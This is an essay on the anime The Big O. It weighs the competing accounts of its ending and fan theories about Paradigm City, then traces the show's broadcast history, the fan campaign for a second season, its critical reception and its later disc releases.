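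Konaka's ending is clearer and, judging by the summary, kinder to Angel, who gets a place at Roger's side without having to arrange a coincidence each time. Its treatment of Dorothy is harder to like. The series shows over 26 Acts that she doesn't need to be human to be taken seriously, so making her human at the last moment looks like a reward for good behavior. Katayama's cut keeps her an android, but it also removes the one detail that would have made it definite to viewers that the new story was not a repeat of the old one.

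Konaka recalls that Cartoon Network wanted a satisfactory ending, and Katayama partly supports this. In the video interview that Ballard introduces, Katayama remembers requests for more action and for a solution to the first season's mystery. He admits that he had not meant to reveal the solution and would have been content with an anthology of adventures in the same city. Toole, however, heard almost the opposite from David Fleming, the series' English translator. Fleming got the impression from corresponding with Konaka that Konaka wanted a definitive ending, while Cartoon Network asked for an open one in case the ratings were good.

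Katayama and Konaka were there, while Fleming was passing on an impression, so their version deserves more weight. But both accounts could be true. A channel can ask for answers when it commissions a season and for room to continue later on, and Cartoon Network did hold an option on 26 further episodes. Fleming's account alone cannot explain the change to the last scene, though. Katayama liked to leave things unexplained, and Konaka's version, with new jobs for Angel and Dorothy, would have set up a third season at least as well as the one Katayama filmed.

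### A simulation, a stage or a story

The SF Encyclopedia states as fact that Paradigm City exists in a virtual reality under the real Angel's control. The monitors, the white grid and the sudden reset fit this interpretation. So does Schwarzwald's ghost, which can take over a machine as a stray program might. A contributor to the discussion in Anime News Network's *Revisiting The Big O* theorizes that somebody built the simulation after a terrible war to find a course of events that would not lead to another, and that it will keep resetting until it produces one.

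He also raises the best objection to his own theory, which is that a program that erases everything should not leave old wreckage in the next version. Another contributor to the thread answers that each run of the city becomes a little more real than the last, like Gordon's synthetic tomatoes, and so is harder to erase completely. This is ingenious and makes better sense of the tomatoes than most explanations do, but nobody in the series confirms it or mentions a computer. The monitors in the control room could also belong to a television studio.

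If the city is a simulation, Norman the butler and Dorothy the android are both programs. They may do different things, but neither is made of flesh, so Dorothy is no more artificial than Norman. Anyone who came in from outside, as Angel may have, would be an exception.

The case for a physical stage starts with the lights, which hang from girders heavy enough to crush a monster and so are real objects. Angel also finds a set underground, and Gordon talks about actors and a director. According to the first contributor to the Anime News Network thread, the companion's design drawings show the city resting on the ruins of an older one, then on rock, and finally on a board, with gears beneath it that are much larger than the Megadeuses. The gears suggest a physical stage, since a simulation would not need machinery to move scenery.

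The same contributor nevertheless rejects the idea that Paradigm City is literally a television programme, as the hero's home town is in the 1998 film *The Truman Show*. He asks why Wayneright would build himself a copper-plated refuge, and how Schwarzwald could survive his own death. Big Venus is a bigger problem, because stagehands can take down a street but cannot make the air and the sea vanish when a robot walks through them. The city also has no audience, unless one counts Angel.

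If the world were a stage, humans and androids would still differ in the way the citizens think they do. Dastun and Dorothy would both have been deceived, since neither knew they were acting, but he would still be a man who bleeds and she would still be a machine who sticks to magnets.

The makers support the reading that the world is an authored story, and this reading also explains the scenes better. It accounts for the book, Angel's constant reappearances and a disc that holds memories of the future. It can also explain the lights and monitors, because an author who thinks of her characters as actors may well give them a stage. Even the pedal in Act 22 is no longer a difficulty, because Roger's visions can be right about the cockpit without having happened if the same person invented both.

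That flexibility is also a weakness, since an author can be used to explain anything, including the writers' mistakes. The explanation also leaves unclear who the citizens are. If they are only characters, then no survivors are living in the city, and it is unclear whose civilization the story keeps going. If they are survivors playing assigned parts, then Angel did not invent them, and they would presumably still be there among the ruins when the story stopped. Katayama speaks of characters and Konaka speaks of ruins, and the summary of their answers does not reconcile the two. Otaku USA Magazine would say that nobody should try, because the series keeps its power by remaining unsolved. That fairly describes Katayama's taste, though he and his colleagues did then explain the plot.

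According to the makers, the important difference in kind is between Angel and Roger, who stand above the story, and everyone else, human or android, who is inside it. Dorothy is an android because Angel wrote her as one, and in Konaka's script she apparently is no longer one when the story starts again.

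## How was the series received, and why did it stop?

*The Big O* would probably have ended at Act 13 if it had depended on its Japanese audience. WOWOW broadcast 13 Acts between 13 October 1999 and 19 January 2000, half the number Konaka's team had outlined. The usual explanation for the shortened run is poor viewing figures. Matthew Roe, who reassessed the series for Anime News Network in 2019, says the run was cut because reviews were middling and the audience dwindled.

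The dates don't fit well with the idea that low viewing figures cut the series to 13 episodes. Katayama told Toole that the planning documents called for 26 episodes, but that the number was down to 13 by the time production started, before anything had aired. Even if the decision came later, viewing figures had little time to affect it, because Toole estimates that 13 episodes take 12 to 18 months to plan and make, and only 14 weeks passed between the first broadcast and the last. Low figures better explain why nobody in Japan then paid for the other 13.

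Act 13 ends as Roger takes Big O out to meet three unknown robots, and a black and white card reads "To Be Continued". Konaka said the writers knew about the cut and chose a cliffhanger, hoping to get the rest made. Katayama gave a different explanation to Toole at the Anime Central convention in 2003, saying there had been time for a hasty farewell to Roger and Dorothy, but he told his staff to make the cliffhanger instead, knowing that a sequel was unlikely. He thought of it as a sort of prank, and as something an old pulp serial would do.

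By then the second season was finished, so it was easy to call a successful gamble a prank. Toole also found Katayama in a teasing mood that weekend. Still, the same title card would have suited both men if Konaka hoped for a sequel and Katayama enjoyed annoying people.

### Letters to Bandai

Cartoon Network picked the series up for Toonami, its afternoon block of action cartoons. Anime News Network's *The official word* (2001) carried the press release announcing the premiere on Monday 2 April 2001 at 5:30 p.m. The channel trimmed the episodes, mostly for violence, and advertised them as one part Bond, one part Bruce Wayne and one part "City Smashing Robot". According to Toole, Toonami ran four episodes a week, so Americans reached the cliffhanger in three weeks instead of three months. At that pace, the last episode would have aired on 23 April, though the Toonami Wiki gives the 18th.

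Toole was already a fan who had been buying the DVDs from Japan, and in the autumn of 2000 he put up a page about the series on his website, Anime Jump. Bandai Entertainment, the American distributor, had so little information about the series that it copied most of a paragraph from him for its publicity. The site later added fan fiction, including a long story in which the rock singer Dennis DeYoung pilots a Megadeus called Mister Roboto. Anime News Network's *Big O Interviews* directed readers to the site for interviews with the English voice actors for Angel, Dorothy and Beck. Toole urged fans to send Bandai Entertainment paper letters. Konaka said on his own website that the staff were willing to make more, and he thanked Toole by name.

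In February 2002 Konaka sent Toole an email headed "Good news from Japan". Mike Lazzo, who ran programming for Adult Swim, Cartoon Network's late-night block, liked the series and had asked his colleague Jason DeMarco to suggest a co-production. Bandai Visual and Sunrise agreed.

The Dot and Line calls this one of the first times that fans revived a programme. Katayama also gave them some credit, telling the magazine *Uchusen* that messages from Americans demanding another season had piled up. Toole thinks the campaign "sort of" worked. DeMarco later said that Bandai made the second season only because Cartoon Network asked. Fans had sent their letters to Bandai, and Lazzo seems to have needed no persuading, so the letters probably helped mainly by making it easier for the Japanese companies to agree.

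### Late nights and low ratings

The new Acts began in Japan on 2 January 2003 and reached Adult Swim on 3 August. Expectations were high. TVWeek's *Cartoon Sets 'Big O' Anime for Late Block* (2003) described the series as the first anime Cartoon Network co-produced and the first action series made specially for Adult Swim. In May, Adult Swim had averaged 249,000 men aged 18 to 24 in the hour from 11:30 p.m., compared with 183,000 for *The Tonight Show*. The channel planned to show the original thirteen episodes uncut and had an option on 26 more episodes, which would have doubled the length of the series.

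It never used the option. Toole recalls the new season doing so poorly that Adult Swim used the text cards between its programmes to complain about the lack of interest. The channel then repeated Act 20 by mistake on the night the finale was due, and the finale aired a week late, on 2 November.

LightningCount (2019), in *The Mike Toole Show*, the discussion thread under Toole's column, collected what the people involved said afterwards. Sean Akins, a Cartoon Network producer, said in January 2005 that the series had done okay but hadn't really taken off. He would love to see the story finished, but thought the series "a little bit too cerebral". DeMarco said in February 2006 that ratings and DVD sales had been middling in both countries. Konaka had put a notice on his website asking whether visitors wanted a third season. In December 2005 he wrote to LightningCount that there was no such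 project, but that the staff could reunite if fans wanted one. According to DeMarco, Konaka had an idea for a third season.

Akins may be right that the new episodes were too cerebral, but the scheduling probably hurt at least as much. More than two years had passed since the cliffhanger, and Toole thinks many fans had moved on. The first season's mostly separate stories had aired four afternoons a week, while the second season told one long and much harder story once a week, late at night. In the discussion of Roe's article on Anime News Network, one viewer remembers struggling to keep track of what things meant from one broadcast to the next. None of this explains the sales in Japan, where the series had never found a large audience.

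DeMarco also contradicts the translator David Fleming, whose impression was that Cartoon Network had wanted an open ending. When a fan asked him about this in 2019, DeMarco said he didn't recall asking Konaka to change the ending, and that the channel had always talked to Konaka about making things clearer. He allowed that Konaka might have felt some pressure anyway. DeMarco was recalling events from sixteen years earlier, but his account agrees with what Konaka and Katayama said.

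### What the critics said

Chris Beveridge, who reviewed the American discs for the website Anime on DVD in 2001, gave the first two volumes an A− and the other two a B+. Toole gave the season 4.5 out of 5 on Anime Jump, though he was hardly neutral by then. Both thought the season's main fault was its missing ending.

Almost everyone liked how the series looked. The blog Wrong Every Time points to the start of Act 9, where a prison wall fills the screen as a flat black shape until a robot strikes it and the black crumbles away to show the machine behind. The blogger credits the storyboards to Akihiko Yamashita, one of the leading artists on *Giant Robo*, and finds Act 8 weaker and more like an ordinary monster-of-the-week story. Roe is much harder on the series but still admires the designs and the fights, and thinks Sahashi never wrote a better score.

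Critics and fans also praised Dorothy's voice in both languages. Reviewing the series for *Forbes* in 2017, Ollie Barder called the cast fantastic and said Akiko Yajima, who plays Dorothy in Japanese, was probably its most notable member. Toole sent Konaka clips of the English version taped off television, and Konaka was struck by how much Lia Sargent sounded like Yajima. Sargent told Toole that she had carefully used Yajima's performance as a reference. She later directed the English dub of the second season.

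Reviewers disagreed about the borrowings. Chris Shepard avoided the television run partly because it looked so much like *Batman*, then watched the discs and found the series "very slick indeed". Anime News Network's early preview called it "not a cheap rip off" and complained instead about the title. The website The Anime Review, however, took the homages as a sign that the makers lacked their own ideas, and Roe says they bog down the story for the sake of another knowing joke. Roe's objection is better, because a borrowed style can still be good, but stopping for a joke takes time away from the story.

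He is less convincing when he sums the series up as "merchandise over style", because Bandai's hobby division had turned the toy down. One fan replied that there was barely any merchandise, a slight exaggeration, since Bandai released a model kit in 2000 and some small figures later.

Opinions of the second season varied more. Allen Divers of Anime News Network gave its first disc an A for story, animation, art and music and complained only about the packaging and extras. Byun (2004), in *The Big O II*, called it "a solid anime series". Andy Patrizio of IGN thought it didn't quite match the first season and that Roger had lost some of his cool and humour. Roe complained of nearly the opposite, that Roger changes far too little given what he has learned. They could both be right, because Roger becomes gloomier without becoming much more active.

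According to the SF Encyclopedia, the worldbuilding, characters and animation are interesting, but the shifts from silly to philosophical do not hold together. Beck, a comic crook dressed all in gold, is a good test of this criticism because he also builds Dorothy's stolen memory drive into Big Fau. Viewers who find that a nasty surprise will probably forgive the changes of tone, while others will feel they are watching two different programmes.

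Reviewers were no happier with the finale than they had been with the cliffhanger. Beveridge wondered whether Konaka was trying to write "one of the most confusing and oblique endings of any series". Patrizio thought the makers had seen *The Truman Show* and *The Matrix* "a few times too many".

### Is the confusion the point?

The harshest complaint was that the last reset showed the story had no shape and had been nonsensical from the beginning. Otaku USA's *The Beauty of the Mysteries That Await in the Shadow* responds by contrasting *The Big O* with the puzzle stories of the producer J. J. Abrams, in which each answer leads to another question and the mysteries exist to keep people watching. It argues that Katayama and Konaka never meant their mystery to have a solution, and that their hero endures because he can live without one. It also argues that a neat explanation would have taken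 away the wonder, and that people would not still have been arguing about the series sixteen years later.

This is a strong defence of leaving the world unexplained. It suits Katayama's taste, and some viewers got the pleasure the magazine describes. A fan who posts on Anime News Network as Top Gun had written several essays, each thousands of words long, trying to work out the history of Paradigm City. He suspected he might have been completely wrong, but says he enjoyed every second.

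Otaku USA goes too far, though, when it says there was never any plan or need for a third season. An option and an idea of Konaka's suggest that at least one of the makers had more to tell, even if they don't amount to a plan. The magazine also admits that the second season had been answering questions quite plainly, about R.D., Alex's scheme and the Union, so viewers had good reason to expect the last answer too. The people still arguing in 2017 were those who had stayed with the series, since viewers who switched off in 2003 had no reason to write essays about it.

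The bigger difficulty is that the same defence would work for almost any muddled ending. A story can keep its secrets and still be well paced, and viewers can notice poor pacing without knowing what the Event was. Another contributor on Anime News Network complains that Roger lets Alex Rosewater walk away and then seems to wait for the finale. Roe makes a similar point about Act 13, which he thinks crams in the material for the second season so hastily that it is a miracle if anyone can follow it.

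### After 2003

Bandai Entertainment closed in 2012, and *The Big O* was among the titles fans most wanted another company to license, according to Otaku USA's review of the later Blu-ray set. Sunrise announced in 2013 that Sentai Filmworks had acquired both seasons. That same year Toonami, by then a late-night block, showed the second season for the first time. Sentai released the Blu-rays in June 2017 with a newer song in place of the original opening, which had imitated Queen's theme for *Flash Gordon*. Two years later, several fans commenting on Toole's column were still upset about the replacement.

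Sato included a small tribute in his 2011 superhero series *Tiger & Bunny*, casting Roger's and Dorothy's voice actors as two villains, and drew new art for the twenty-fifth anniversary in 2024. Opinion had still been divided at the twentieth. Roe, who had loved the series when he was younger, now found it "an entertainingly disappointing ride", while Toole wondered whether it was time to write some more letters. Wrong Every Time, which began working through the Acts soon afterwards, warmly praised the change of direction in Act 14 and called it more boldly surreal than anything in the first season.

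The distributor Discotek Media announced a new edition at the Otakon convention in August 2026, as Anime Trending's *Discotek Media Announces New Blu-ray Releases of Toradora!, Mawaru Penguindrum & More* (2026) reported. The retailer Anime Corner Store gave the release date as 27 October. *Big O: The Complete Paradigm* has all 26 episodes on two discs, in Japanese and English, with a surround-sound English track for the second season and a list price of $49.95. In the Polish article *Zapomniana perełka science fiction od Cartoon Network powraca*, Krajewski (2026) welcomed the set because the series had long been legally available only on Prime Video in certain countries, but regretted that it contained no new episodes.

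In Britain, Reid (2010) enjoyed the first season and hoped someone would release the second so he could learn what happened forty years before the story. The distributor's shop page lists the new discs as Region A, so an ordinary British player won't play them.
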